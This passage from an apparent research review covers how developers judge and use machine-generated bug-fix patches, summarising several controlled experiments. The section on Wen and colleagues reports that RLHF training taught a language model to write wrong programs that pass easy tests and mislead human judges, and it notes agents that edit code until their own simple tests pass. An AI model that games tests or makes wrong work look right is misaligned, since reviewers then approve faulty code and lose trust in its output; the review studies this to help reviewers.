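Wrong labels are also hard to get rid of. Another of the ten is jGenProg's patch for Math-73, a bug in a program that searches for a point where a function equals zero. The developers added a check that raises an error if the function has the same sign at both ends of the search range. In 49 generated tests, the developers' version raises an error and the patched program doesn't. But *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019), which shares three researchers with the paper on generated tests, presents what seems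 to be the same patch as identical to the developers' fix and counts its automatic classifier's rejection of the patch as a mistake. The patch lacks the developers' check and instead replaces one call to the solver with another that leaves out the user's starting guess.

### Judging code without the right answer

A reviewer of an agent's pull request is in a position closer to that of the judges in the experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The worry was that this training might make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

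Ten university students with Python experience judged programs that a language model had written to solve competition-style problems. They saw each problem but no correct solution, and had ten minutes per program, during which they could write and run their own tests. They were paid more for correct verdicts. Students rated their confidence that each program was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. The programs came from two versions of a small model, one before the extra training and one after it, and the students didn't know which one they were judging.

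Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train the model, so they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this stand-in because students in their pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. It predicted the students' verdicts nearly as well as one student's verdicts predicted another's (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

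After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of correct programs hardly rose. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%. In the earlier example, where 30% of incoming patches were wrong, that increase would raise the share of approved patches that are wrong from 12% to 19%.

The students put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still did worse on them, although with so few people the result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the full set of tests instead, people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones far less often.

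The students' explanations suggest why they approved the programs. Many began by looking for typical mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, so students gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. These programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program was more convincing than the untrained model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

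Most of the additional wrong approvals came from students who were 75% confident. Their doubts no longer showed in the results once the researchers turned confidence into a yes or no. The same thing happens on a pull request when a reviewer with doubts clicks approve.

The experiment is old and used a small model. Its judges were students reading whole programs, and maintainers reading a diff in a project they know may do much better. Its exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to current agents. The mechanism is more likely to apply, because it needs only a model that learns to pass easy tests and a reviewer who relies on easy tests. An agent that edits its code until its own simple tests pass creates a similar problem for reviewers, even if its makers never trained it on human approval.

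The students' error rates were 30 to 48%, compared with 3 to 5% for the developers who judged the 189 patches. A large part of the gap is probably due to the correct fix, which only the developers could see, but the two groups also differed in experience and judged different kinds of code. The developers' errors were also measured against their own majority, which makes their rate look lower than it would against an independent standard.

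### What readers overlook

The ten mislabelled patches give some idea of which mistakes careful readers miss. The generated tests found a wrong result in three of them. Another three failed to raise an error where the developers' version raises one, two raised an error where it doesn't, and the two for Lang-43 ran out of memory. Ten is a small sample, and these categories describe how each fault showed up in testing, not the fault itself. Still, they suggest that people comparing two patches focus on how the code handles ordinary input and think less about what should happen on bad input.

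A patch can also silence a symptom. In another JFreeChart bug, Chart-17, the program crashed when it cloned a time series with no items, because `clone()` asked for a copy running from item 0 to item −1. The method that makes copies checks for requests that end before they start, and it raised an error. The developers rewrote `clone()` so that it no longer makes this request. The patch by the repair tool Nopol, which Ye, Gu and colleagues reproduce, leaves `clone()` alone and changes the check:

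```java
if (end < start) {
    if (this.data.size() == this.range.length()) {
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("..");
    }
}
```

The program now raises the error only if the number of items in the series equals the number of characters in a string called `range`. Nobody would want that rule, but at a glance it looks like a sensible extra condition on an error that was raised too often.

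The same patch also affects any other code that asks for a copy with the start and end swapped. That code used to get an error, and now it usually won't. The diff doesn't show it, so a reviewer has to search for the method's other callers. The two wrong patches for Lang-43 have a similar fault, since they affect text without quotation marks, which had nothing to do with the bug.

Missing cases may be the hardest errors to see. A diff shows what a patch changes, so a case that the patch doesn't handle isn't in it. Patches with missing cases are also common, making up about a third of the rejected agent patches that Yu and colleagues examined by hand.

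### An order for reading

A reviewer who opens the diff first gets an explanation of the bug from it before forming their own, and if the patch passes the tests, that explanation will usually be believable. It is better to read the diff third.

A reviewer should first use the bug report and the old code to write a sentence or two on what goes wrong and where. For Chart-17 that would be "cloning an empty series asks for a copy that ends at item −1". A patch that changes the check but leaves that request alone then looks suspicious straight away. A reviewer who can't write the sentence is like the researchers who left 12 of 84 patches undecided, and should ask someone who knows the code. This advice is based on cases like these, not on a controlled comparison of reviewers who did and didn't follow it.

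The reviewer can then predict the fix by deciding roughly where the change should go, what should be different afterwards and what should stay the same. The prediction should be about behaviour, not wording. It gives the reviewer a rough substitute for the developers' fix that the 35 developers could consult. The evidence for this step is indirect. People judged patches far better with a correct fix beside them, but that comparison is between studies that also differed in other ways, and a reviewer's own prediction may be wrong.

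The reviewer then opens the diff, compares it with the prediction, and asks on which inputs each difference would matter. If the patch adds or moves a condition, the reviewer works out what happens when the condition is true and when it is false. Comparison has the most direct evidence behind it, because the 35 developers and the makers of the repair tools used it. It can still miss wrong patches, since at least 10 of the 97 patches that the makers judged equivalent were wrong.

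A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't always wrong. In one of the six false alarms that Ye and colleagues found, the two results differed only in the fifteenth decimal place. In another, the machine's patch reports an invalid number that the developers' fix silently ignores, and the machine's version is arguably better.

The last step is to try to show that the patch is wrong by looking for a counterexample, an input on which the patched program does the wrong thing. The best evidence for this step is the ten mislabelled patches, whose makers had read and approved them but changed their minds when they saw a specific input that failed. The students' experience suggests that a few easy inputs add little, because a wrong patch may well pass them. Empty, missing and reversed inputs are more promising, as are inputs that should raise an error.

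The input also has to be one the program is supposed to handle. One false alarm came from a generated test that set the accuracy of a calculation to about −1,397, which is meaningless.

If a reviewer still doubts a patch, it may help to look at it again later. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against a majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. Nobody asked the majority to look again, so it is unknown how many would have switched the other way.

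## Fixing a bug with a suggested patch in hand

The people in the reading experiments only had to say whether code was correct. A developer fixing a bug can submit a suggested patch unchanged, edit it, take a hint from it, or ignore it. A wrong suggestion might therefore do little harm, since the developer can still find the right fix. Several research groups have tested this by giving people the same bugs with a good patch, a bad patch or no patch, and checking the fixes they submitted.

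### Popular and unpopular patches

Tao and colleagues ran the first large experiment, the one that included Rhino's emptied loop, with 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. The participants worked on up to five real bugs, with the bug reports and the tests. For each bug they also had either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches made by repair tools. Tao and colleagues warned them that a patch might not fix the bug, claimed to be holding back extra tests, and asked them to justify each fix.

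The participants submitted 337 fixes, and three evaluators compared them with the projects' own fixes. People who had only the method name got 52 of 109 fixes correct (48%). Those with a "high-quality" patch got 82 of 116 correct (71%), and those with a "low-quality" patch got 37 of 112 correct (33%).

Tao and colleagues labelled the more popular patch for each bug "high-quality" and the other "low-quality", based on an earlier survey in which 85 developers and students ranked the patches by how acceptable they found them. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the high-quality patch was correct for only three of the five bugs. One of the two patches for a bug in a mathematics library replaces the condition `fa * fb >= 0.0` with `fa * fb > 0.0 || fa * fb >= 0.0`, which is true in exactly the same cases. The 33%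 is therefore the result for less popular patches, which is not quite the same as the result for wrong ones.

The fall from 48% to 33% could also be chance. Its p-value was 0.09 after Tao and colleagues controlled for the bug, the type of participant and years of Java experience. The evidence for the improvement from the popular patches was much stronger.

How much a patch helped depended on the bug. In Rhino-192226, which participants found hardest, the program crashes five lines below the place that needs a new condition. Nobody who had only the method name or the unpopular patch fixed it, but 70% of the fixes from people with the popular patch were correct. On the easiest bug, which needed only a null check, people with just the method name did better than either group with a patch.

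### A right patch, a wrong patch or none

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, ran a cleaner test because they sorted their patches by correctness rather than popularity. They recruited 40 graduate students and final-year undergraduates, with a median of six years of programming experience but less than two years of Java. For each of nine bugs from Defects4J, a repair tool had produced a correct patch and a wrong patch that passes all the project's tests.

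Each student worked on four bugs, with about 30 minutes for each. In random order, they had only the tests for one bug, the developers' own fix for another, a tool's correct patch for a third and a tool's wrong patch for the fourth. They didn't know where a suggestion came from or whether it was right, but the instructions told them that a fix can pass all the tests and still be wrong.

Eladawy and colleagues compared the submitted fixes with the known patches, then ran the project's tests and large sets of generated tests on those that didn't match. They read the remaining six themselves. A failing fix in this table is one that didn't pass the project's tests.

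| Suggestion | Correct fix | Overfitting fix | Failing fix | No fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| Tool's wrong patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Tool's correct patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Developers' fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The last two rows add up to more than 40 because nine sessions appear in both. For one bug, the tool's correct patch was the same as the developers' fix.

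With a wrong patch, 27 of 40 sessions (67.5%) ended in an overfitting fix, compared with 6 of 40 (15%) without a suggestion. Correct fixes fell from 15 to 8, and sessions with no fix fell from 15 to 3. The 12 fewer sessions with no fix could account for most of the 21 extra overfitting fixes, though the counts don't show what any one student would have done without the patch. Having fewer sessions with no fix probably isn't an improvement, because a team with no fix knows the bug is still there, while a team with an overfitting fix will probably close the bug report.

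When a tool suggested a correct patch, all but one session ended in a correct fix. Without any suggestion, 6 of the 25 fixes that students submitted were overfitting, so the tools aren't the only cause of such fixes.

### Where the 14,000% comes from

Eladawy and colleagues report that a correct suggestion increases debugging success by 14,000% and a wrong one decreases it by 65%. Both figures are changes in odds (successes divided by failures), and they come from a statistical model, not directly from the table.

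Without a suggestion, the odds of a correct fix were 15 to 25, or 0.6. With a tool's correct patch they were 44 to 1, about 73 times as high. With a wrong patch they were 8 to 32, or 0.25, which is 58% lower than without a suggestion. The model's estimates are more extreme, at 140 times as high and 65% lower, because it accounts for differences between students and between bugs. Its ratios describe the same student on the same bug with and without a suggestion. The raw figures pool easy and hard pairings of student and bug, which makes the effects look smaller.

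| | Share of sessions with a correct fix | Change in share | Change in raw odds | Change in the model's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 37.5% | | | |
| Tool's correct patch | 97.8% | 2.6 times as high | 73 times as high | 140 times as high |
| Tool's wrong patch | 20.0% | 47% lower | 58% lower | 65% lower |

Eladawy and colleagues write that a student with a correct suggestion is about 140 times more likely to submit a correct fix. The 140 is a ratio of odds, because a probability that starts at 37.5% can rise to at most 2.7 times its value. The 65% fall is also in the odds, although they call it a fall in the probability.

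The 140 is also unstable, because it depends on a single failed session out of 45. With two failures, the raw odds would have been 21.5 instead of 44. The fall in correct fixes after a wrong patch is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), much like the one Tao and colleagues found. The rise in overfitting fixes is far more certain (p < 0.0001). For a team deciding whether to show developers unchecked patches, the useful figures are the fall in the share of correct fixes from 37.5% to 20% and the rise in the share of overfitting fixes from 15% to 67.5%.

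### Doubting a patch and submitting it anyway

Some of the students noticed problems with the wrong patches. After each bug, the students rated the suggested patch from 0 to 10, and the wrong patches averaged 6.05, compared with 8.75 for the tools' correct patches and 8.17 for the developers' fixes. One student thought the wrong patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". Another suspected a patch wasn't correct but still found it helpful for removing the error.

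Most of the students who had doubts submitted their fixes anyway. They had only half an hour, and a doubtful fix that passed the tests may have seemed better than nothing. A developer with a queue of bugs faces a similar choice.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, asked participants directly whether they thought a patch was correct. They had 20 graduate students fix eight bugs from Defects4J. Four worked without help, four had a ranked list of suspicious lines, and twelve had reports from one of three repair tools. Each report contained a correct patch, a wrong patch or only a log of failed attempts. The students recognised 21 of 23 correct patches but only 5 of 21 wrong ones. If the other answers all count as approvals, the false acceptance rate was 76%, much higher than in the experiments where people only read patches or programs.

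When students had a wrong patch, 23% of the fixes they submitted were correct, compared with 70% when they had the list of suspicious lines and 88% when they had a correct patch. Some students with the list fixed Math-73, a bug whose jGenProg patch also fooled experts. Nobody with a report from SimFix or ACS did, and both of those reports contained a wrong patch.

The reports barely changed how many bugs the students fixed. Each group attempted 32 tasks. The group without help fixed 17 correctly, the group with the list fixed 16, and the groups with PraPR and SimFix reports fixed 15 each. About a third of each tool's reports contained a correct patch, a third contained only wrong ones and a third contained none, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

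A student who understands a bug is more likely to notice that a patch doesn't fix it. Eladawy and colleagues asked students after the session what caused each bug, and didn't count answers that only named the symptom, such as "It was due to a null pointer exception". After sessions with a wrong patch, 30 of 40 answers did not show that the student understood the bug, compared with 27 of 89 after sessions with a correct patch.

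Students who didn't understand the bug usually submitted the suggested patch, about equally often when it was wrong (23 of 30) as when it was correct (20 of 27). Whether their fix was right therefore depended on which patch they had. A short written answer is a rough measure of understanding, and Eladawy and colleagues give no comparable figure for sessions without a suggestion, so the data can't show whether having a patch makes people understand less.

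Nine in ten students said the patches had helped them find or fix the bugs, and only one said the patches had confused him. The students rated their likelihood of using such a tool at 9 out of 10. A team's developers could rate a repair tool just as highly in a survey while its wrong patches go into the program.

### Several patches to choose from

Some tools offer several patches, which raises the chance that at least one is correct. Cambronero and colleagues tested whether developers can pick out the correct one. Their twelve participants, all doctoral students at MIT with at least four years of programming experience, fixed one bug in the image library libtiff and one in PHP. Six knew only which line was faulty. The other six had five patches for each bug, all of which changed that line and passed the tests, but only one was correct.

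The patches didn't help. Both groups submitted about the same number of correct fixes and took about as long to submit their first. The group with patches submitted 12 fixes, of which 7 were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of these were wrong. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

In the PHP bug, this condition should not have been there at all:

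```c
if (len > s1_len - offset) {
    len = s1_len - offset;
}
```

The correct patch adds `&& !(1)` to the condition, making it always false, which has the same effect as deleting the block. One of the five libtiff patches disables a block in the same way, but that patch is wrong because the condition needed a 2 instead of a 1. The participants spent only about 3% of their time on these two patches. Cambronero and colleagues think the participants avoided patches that changed a lot. Deleting code is often a sign of a wrong patch, as GenProg's record shows, but a developer who rules it out in advance will miss the cases where deletion is correct.

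Liang, Ji and colleagues, in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*, studied larger sets of patches, including two sets in which every patch was wrong. They gave 30 computer science students four bugs from Defects4J and 30 minutes for each. For each bug, ten students worked without patches, ten had a set of patches from 13 repair tools, and ten had the same set with a tool for filtering it. The table shows how many students in each group fixed each bug.

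| Bug | Patches in the set | Correct patches | No patches | Patches | Patches and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-9 | 26 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Math-41 | 48 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Lang-14 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Lang-22 | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two sets without a correct patch had opposite effects. On Lang-22, the number of students who succeeded fell from 10 to 5, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 on Fisher's exact test, a check for small counts). On Lang-14, it rose from 5 to 8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the patches. The Lang-14 patches included part of the right code, and one student said they had shown which method to call, while the Lang-22 patches were meaningless. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the sets also differed in size.

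Math-41 shows how a wrong patch can lead people to the wrong place. The program calculates the weighted variance, a measure of spread, for part of a list of numbers. It should add up only the weights for that part, but it adds up all of them:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < weights.length; i++) {
    sumWts += weights[i];
}
```

The correct patch starts the loop at `begin` and stops it at `begin + length`. Two of the wrong patches leave the loop unchanged and edit a condition in a different method. The original condition makes that method return a variance of zero if the part contains a single number, which is correct because a single number has no spread. One patch changes `length == 1` to `length == 5`, and the other makes the condition true for every odd length. Both patches make the failing test get zero and pass.

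The filtering tool, InPaFer, presents yes-or-no questions about what the program should do and removes the patches that conflict with the answers. For Math-41, one question is whether the line that sets the variance to zero should run in the failing test. Answering "no" removes both wrong patches.

With the filter, 39 of 40 sessions ended in a correct fix, compared with 28 with the plain patches and 24 without any. Several students said the questions had helped them understand the bug, even when they wrote the fix themselves. Liang and colleagues were testing their own tool, though, and it can't help with every bug. In a simulation with every answer correct, it removed all the wrong patches for 42 of 88 bugs but had no useful question for 21.

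### Do wrong suggestions slow people down?

Neither Eladawy and colleagues' experiment nor Tao and colleagues' shows that low-quality suggestions slow debugging compared with having no suggestion, although Eladawy and colleagues write that such suggestions hurt debugging speed and that the two sets of results agree. The table gives the average session time for each type of patch in the three experiments that report it. The last column divides that time by the share of fixes that were correct, to estimate the minutes spent per correct fix.

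| Experiment | Help | Minutes per session | Correct | Minutes per correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Method name | 17.3 | 48% | 36 |
| | Unpopular patch | 16.3 | 33% | 49 |
| | Popular patch | 14.7 | 71% | 21 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Suspicious lines | 21.8 | 70% | 31 |
| | Wrong patch | 17.0 | 23% | 74 |
| | Correct patch | 19.8 | 88% | 23 |
| Eladawy and colleagues | Tests only | 24.9 | 38% | 66 |
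| | Tool's wrong patch | 23.5 | 20% | 118 |
| | Tool's correct patch | 19.6 | 98% | 20 |
| | Developers' fix | 16.6 | 89% | 19 |

In all three experiments, people with a wrong or unpopular patch finished a little sooner than people without a patch, but the differences are probably noise. Tao and colleagues found that the kind of help explained only 1% of the variation in time, compared with 16% for the bug and 20% for the type of participant. In the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues, the difference between having a wrong patch and having none had a p-value of 0.98.

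In two of the three experiments, people took longer with a wrong patch than with a correct one. Students with a wrong patch took about seven minutes longer than students with the developers' fix (p = 0.001), and about four minutes longer than those with a tool's correct patch (p = 0.10). Eladawy and colleagues say in one place that people were slower with the developers' fixes than with the wrong patches, but their averages show the opposite. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the students with wrong patches were the fastest group.

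The last column, time per correct fix, shows the larger harm. Participants given a wrong patch were no slower to submit, but fewer of their fixes were right, so each correct fix took more than twice as long in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and nearly twice as long in Eladawy and colleagues'. Tao's and Zhang's percentages leave out tasks with no submitted fix, so their figures in that column are too low.

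The 30-minute limit hides any slowdown in people who would have needed longer, and it probably cut off many of the 15 sessions that had no suggestion and ended without a fix. Without the limit, the average time for students who had only the tests would have been higher, which makes it even less likely that wrong patches slowed students down compared with having no patch.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants took longer to judge incorrect patches. The students reported spending 10.3 minutes on a wrong patch and 7.3 on a correct one. Large sets of poor patches may also slow people down. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2020), in a preprint with the same title as the later paper, report that plain patches made the students slower on Math-41 and Lang-22, the two bugs on which the patches also reduced the number of successes, but faster on the other two.

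The clearest case comes from an experiment in which people couldn't pass off a wrong fix as a right one. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, gave 25 volunteers nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers specify what each piece of code must achieve. AutoProof, a verification tool, tries to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Ten volunteers could ask a language model, GPT-4o mini, for help, and the other fifteen could not use AI.

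The group with the model solved fewer tasks and submitted more wrong solutions. On tasks they failed to solve, they often spent far longer than the other group. From the recordings, Huang and colleagues describe a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggests a wrong fix, AutoProof rejects it, and the programmer keeps trying to repair it. Nobody with the model solved the hardest task. The groups were small, four people assigned to the AI group never took part, and Huang and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The model was also small and is now old.

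These results fit with the others if the effect of a wrong suggestion depends on how good the checks are. When a wrong patch passes all the tests, the developer submits it on time and the error goes into the program. If a stronger check rejects the patch, the developer notices the error but may spend a long time trying to repair the patch. No experiment has compared weak and strong checks with the same people and patches, so this is only a likely explanation. It implies that a team that adds better checks should expect some developers to take longer.

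### Staying close to the suggestion

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, even a bad one. A suggested patch gives a developer two starting points: a place in the code and a kind of edit.

If a patch changes the right place, the developer has little searching left to do. This probably explains much of the gain on Rhino-192226, where the crash happened some lines below the fault. On Chart-9, nearly all of the 26 patches, including most of the wrong ones, changed the faulty code, and students said this helped them find it.

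Pointing a developer to the wrong place is a bigger problem when a patch that passes the tests comes with it. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues gave some people a ranked list of suspicious lines and no patches. The faulty lines for the bugs Chart-9 and Math-41 were 13th and 18th on their lists, and 11 of the 20 participants said they would stop using a list if its first three lines were wrong. A bad list is easy to abandon because editing those lines doesn't fix anything. The wrong patches for Math-41 also point to the wrong place, but they pass the test, so the developer has less reason to look elsewhere.

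People can also be anchored to the existing code. This seems to have happened to the participants who avoided the patches that switched off a block, and to some of the students in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The fix for the bug Lang-10 only deletes code, and none of the four students without help found it, perhaps because such fixes are rare. Some of the students with reports from the tool PraPR, which included the correct deletion, did fix the bug. So a suggestion can also get people away from their own bad starting point.

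None of these experiments measured anchoring separately. The 27 overfitting fixes could have come from students who believed the wrong patch, or from students who doubted it but had nothing better to submit. The average rating of 6.05 suggests there were some of both. Warning developers about wrong patches gives the first group a reason to look elsewhere, but the second group also needs an acceptable way to say that they don't have a fix.

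### How to use a suggestion and when to discard it

Apart from InPaFer's questions, nobody has tested a procedure for working with suggested patches. The steps here are inferences from the experiments.

The developer should run the failing test and find out what goes wrong before opening the patch, for the same reason that a reviewer should read the diff late. The developer should then check whether anything has gone wrong by the point in the program that the patch changes, separately from judging the change itself. A debugger, which pauses a running program and shows its values, usually makes this quick. A patch that changes code where nothing has gone wrong yet needs a very good explanation. In Math-41, `length` still has the right value when the program reaches the condition that the wrong patches change. The first wrong value appears later, when the loop has added up too many weights.

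Applying the patch as an experiment is then worthwhile, even if it looks wrong. If the program passes the test by returning a variance of zero, the developer learns that the test accepts zero and can't be relied on to confirm any other fix. A wrong patch may also contain something useful, such as the method the students needed for Lang-14.

Before submitting a fix, the developer should be able to explain the cause of the bug ("the loop adds the weights of the whole list") and not just the symptom ("the variance is wrong"). A good explanation also lets the developer predict another input on which the old code fails. Here that could be a part with four numbers, where the patch that checks for a length of five doesn't fix the error. If the patch fails on the predicted input, the developer should discard it.

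Discarding a patch means restoring the original code and starting again from the failing test. Adjusting the patch until it also handles the new input is much like what the repair tool did, and may produce a patch that overfits to one more test. The same applies to asking a language model for one correction after another. In the experiment with AutoProof, people sent an average of 2.8 messages on tasks they solved and 3.6 on tasks they didn't. A limit of three or four attempts therefore seems reasonable, although the difference is small.

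If there are several patches, the developer can save time by finding a difference in how they behave, such as whether a certain line runs, and deciding which behaviour is right. This may rule out many patches at once. Patches that delete code or change a lot should stay in the comparison until there is a reason to reject them.

If the developer runs out of time before they can explain the bug, the patch should not go in as a normal fix just because it passes the tests. The developer can leave the bug open, or submit the patch as a draft with a note on what remains unexplained. In the experiments, students recorded their doubts in a questionnaire afterwards, but on a real project doubts are only useful if they reach the person who decides whether to merge.

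## Choosing who reviews

A team can send a machine-generated patch to whoever is free or to its most senior engineer. Choosing the senior engineer makes sense only if experienced people are better at catching wrong patches that pass the tests. Experience could mean years of programming, fluency in the language, security training or knowledge of the particular code, and a person can have one of these without the others. There is little evidence about any of them. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) found that only 17 of 260 papers on program repair included any study of people, and one of those 17 relied on a single developer.

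### Years of programming

In Tao and colleagues' experiment with popular and unpopular patches, software engineers and Mechanical Turk workers fixed more bugs correctly than graduate students. After adjusting for the bug, the kind of help and years of Java experience, an engineer's odds of a correct fix were about 2.8 times a graduate student's, and a Mechanical Turk worker's were about 2.5 times (p = 0.02 for both). The Mechanical Turk workers had to explain how to fix a bug before they could take part, and 20 of the 23 were developers. Each extra year of Java experience raised the odds of a correct fix by about 13% (p = 0.02).

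The gap in success rates between the groups may be smaller than it looks. The graduate students worked in a supervised session and submitted fixes for 216 of 220 tasks. The engineers and Mechanical Turk workers worked online and submitted fixes for only 121 of 255. Tao and colleagues excluded tasks that people skipped or gave up on, so if the online participants skipped the bugs they couldn't fix, their reported success rate is too high.

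Experience didn't clearly protect people from bad patches. Tao and colleagues split the 72 people who reported their years of Java experience at the average of 4.4 years. In the more experienced group, 60% of fixes were correct when people had only the name of the faulty method, 76% when they had a popular patch and 45% when they had an unpopular one. With an unpopular patch, experienced people did about as well as less experienced people with no patch, who got 44% of fixes right.

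The less experienced half rose from 44% to 74% with a popular patch, a gain of 30 points, compared with 16 for the experienced half. When Tao and colleagues tested whether the effect of a patch depends on experience, the p-value was 0.55, so the difference could easily be chance and is weak evidence that novices benefit more from good patches.

The patch mattered more than the reviewer's Java experience. In the statistical model, a popular patch raised the odds of a correct fix as much as ten more years of Java experience, and an unpopular patch lowered them as much as having four or five fewer years. These comparisons are rough because the model treats every year as equally useful and the harm from unpopular patches is uncertain.

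### What 40 students can't settle

Eladawy and colleagues found no significant relationship between years of programming and whether participants submitted a fix, whether the fix was correct, or how quickly they worked. Experienced students were also no better at rating wrong patches lower than correct ones. Eladawy and colleagues call this surprising and potentially encouraging, since it suggests repair tools could be useful to both novices and experts.

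The experiment was too small to show that. Each student had a wrong patch for only one bug, and only 8 of those 40 sessions ended in a correct fix. If the more experienced half of the students had produced 6 of the 8 correct fixes, their success rate would have been three times that of the other half, but Fisher's exact test would still give a p-value of 0.24. Only a split of 7 to 1 or 8 to 0 would have been significant. The models that Eladawy and colleagues used are somewhat more sensitive than Fisher's test, but they rely on the same 8 successes.

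The students were also too similar in Java experience. Their median was 1.75 years, and none had more than 8. A manager choosing between a new hire and someone with 15 years of Java experience learns little from a comparison of students with one and three years.

Another problem is the measure of experience. The 40 students reported how many years they had been programming in general, and their answers ranged from 1 to 41. The student who answered 41 probably accounts for more than half of the variance in experience, and a single extreme value like this can hide a real trend among the others. The answer may be a typing error, because the oldest recorded age was 34, although the ages of 13 students are missing.

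Neither experiment, then, shows that experience protects people from wrong patches, but neither rules it out.

### When a proof checker catches the mistakes

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, where a tool checked every fix by mathematical proof, the effect of using a language model depended on the kind of experience people had. Those with less than five years of programming solved clearly more tasks with the model than without it, while those with five years or more solved fewer. The effect of experience with the Eiffel language was less clear, but people who knew it best seemed to gain the most from the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that these people had learned to recognise bad advice about Eiffel code.

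Only ten people had the model, so each of these groups contained at most a handful. Huang and colleagues could not compare participants by experience with proof tools because too few had any.

The less experienced programmers sent the model an average of 25 messages and used its output 10 times. The experienced programmers sent 4.9 messages and used its output 0.9 times. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that experienced people get to the point faster. They may also have trusted the model less. Either way, using the model didn't make them more successful than experienced people without it.

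The proof tool rejected wrong fixes, so the novices could try one suggestion after another without much risk. Their gain therefore isn't evidence that novices can judge patches, and ordinary tests don't give the same protection against an overfitting patch.

### Beginners reading code

The clearest evidence on inexperience comes from beginners. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 32 students who had taken one introductory Python course. Each student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. The student then read a version written by Code Llama, a language model, and predicted what that version would actually return. Half of the versions were wrong, and the researchers warned the students that the code might have bugs.

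One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. The wrong version reversed each word again after sorting, so given `cat` and `dog`, it returned `dog` and `cat` instead of `god` and `tac`.

Students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 33% of the programs, and they did worse on incorrect programs than on correct ones. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the program as for the description when the program returned something else. They were apparently working out what the code was meant to do instead of what it did. A reviewer who does this with an overfitting patch will approve it.

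Many of the difficulties were basic. Eighteen students came across Python features they didn't know, such as the notation for reversing a word, and 13 didn't understand a library function. A professional with a year or two of Python would know most of these, so the results don't apply to junior developers. They may apply to an experienced programmer reviewing a patch in an unfamiliar language, but Zi and colleagues didn't test that.

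Students also struggle with repairs to their own programs. Kurniawan, Poskitt and colleagues (2023), in *How Helpful do Novice Programmers Find the Feedback of an Automated Repair*, gave 20 students CLARA, a tool that compares a student's program with known correct solutions and proposes changes. Three of the eight novices said the proposals were hard to decipher, partly because CLARA used its own internal variable names. Students found it more useful to learn where the mistake was than to see the fix. The intermediate students were more positive than the novices about whether the feedback was adequate.

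Showing junior reviewers good patches may not be enough to train them. Kurniawan and colleagues describe an experiment by Reis and colleagues with 42 novices, in which students who used the repair tool CLARA solved problems faster than students who had only test cases, but did no better on a later test.

Repairs seem more useful to teaching assistants than to novices. In *A Feasibility Study of Using Automated Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (2017), Yi, Ahmed and colleagues applied repair tools to students' programs from a C course. Kurniawan and colleagues report that the repairs helped teaching assistants grade more efficiently. *TipsC* (2018), apparently describing the same study, adds that the repairs weren't suitable as hints for novices. It describes teaching assistants as typically students with a few years of programming, so they weren't experts. But they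 presumably knew what each exercise required, which may partly explain why the repairs helped them.

### Noticing a fault and finding the fix

A reviewer has to notice that a patch is wrong but, unlike the developer fixing the bug, doesn't have to find the right change. People can notice a bug without knowing how to fix it. In the study by Zi and colleagues, 16 students said they had thought a program was wrong but couldn't predict its output. Ten of them could say exactly where the program departed from the description, while the other six knew only that there was a bug. Students made some of these comments after seeing the right answers, so hindsight may have made them seem more perceptive than they were.

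The students in the experiment by Eladawy and colleagues likewise gave wrong patches lower ratings but usually submitted overfitting fixes anyway.

Experience seems to help people find the right fix, since Tao and colleagues found that more years of Java led to more correct fixes. Eladawy and colleagues tested whether experience helps people notice a wrong patch, but their null result is too weak to settle the question. There is therefore some evidence for choosing an experienced person to repair a rejected patch, but much less for choosing one to decide whether to reject it.

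An experienced reviewer may still have an indirect advantage. Someone who could have fixed the bug can probably make a better prediction to compare the diff with, though these experiments didn't measure that.

A less experienced reviewer who suspects a patch is wrong but can't say how to fix it should also be able to withhold approval and pass the bug to someone else. If the team expects a better fix with every objection, some reviewers will keep correct objections to themselves.

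### Security training

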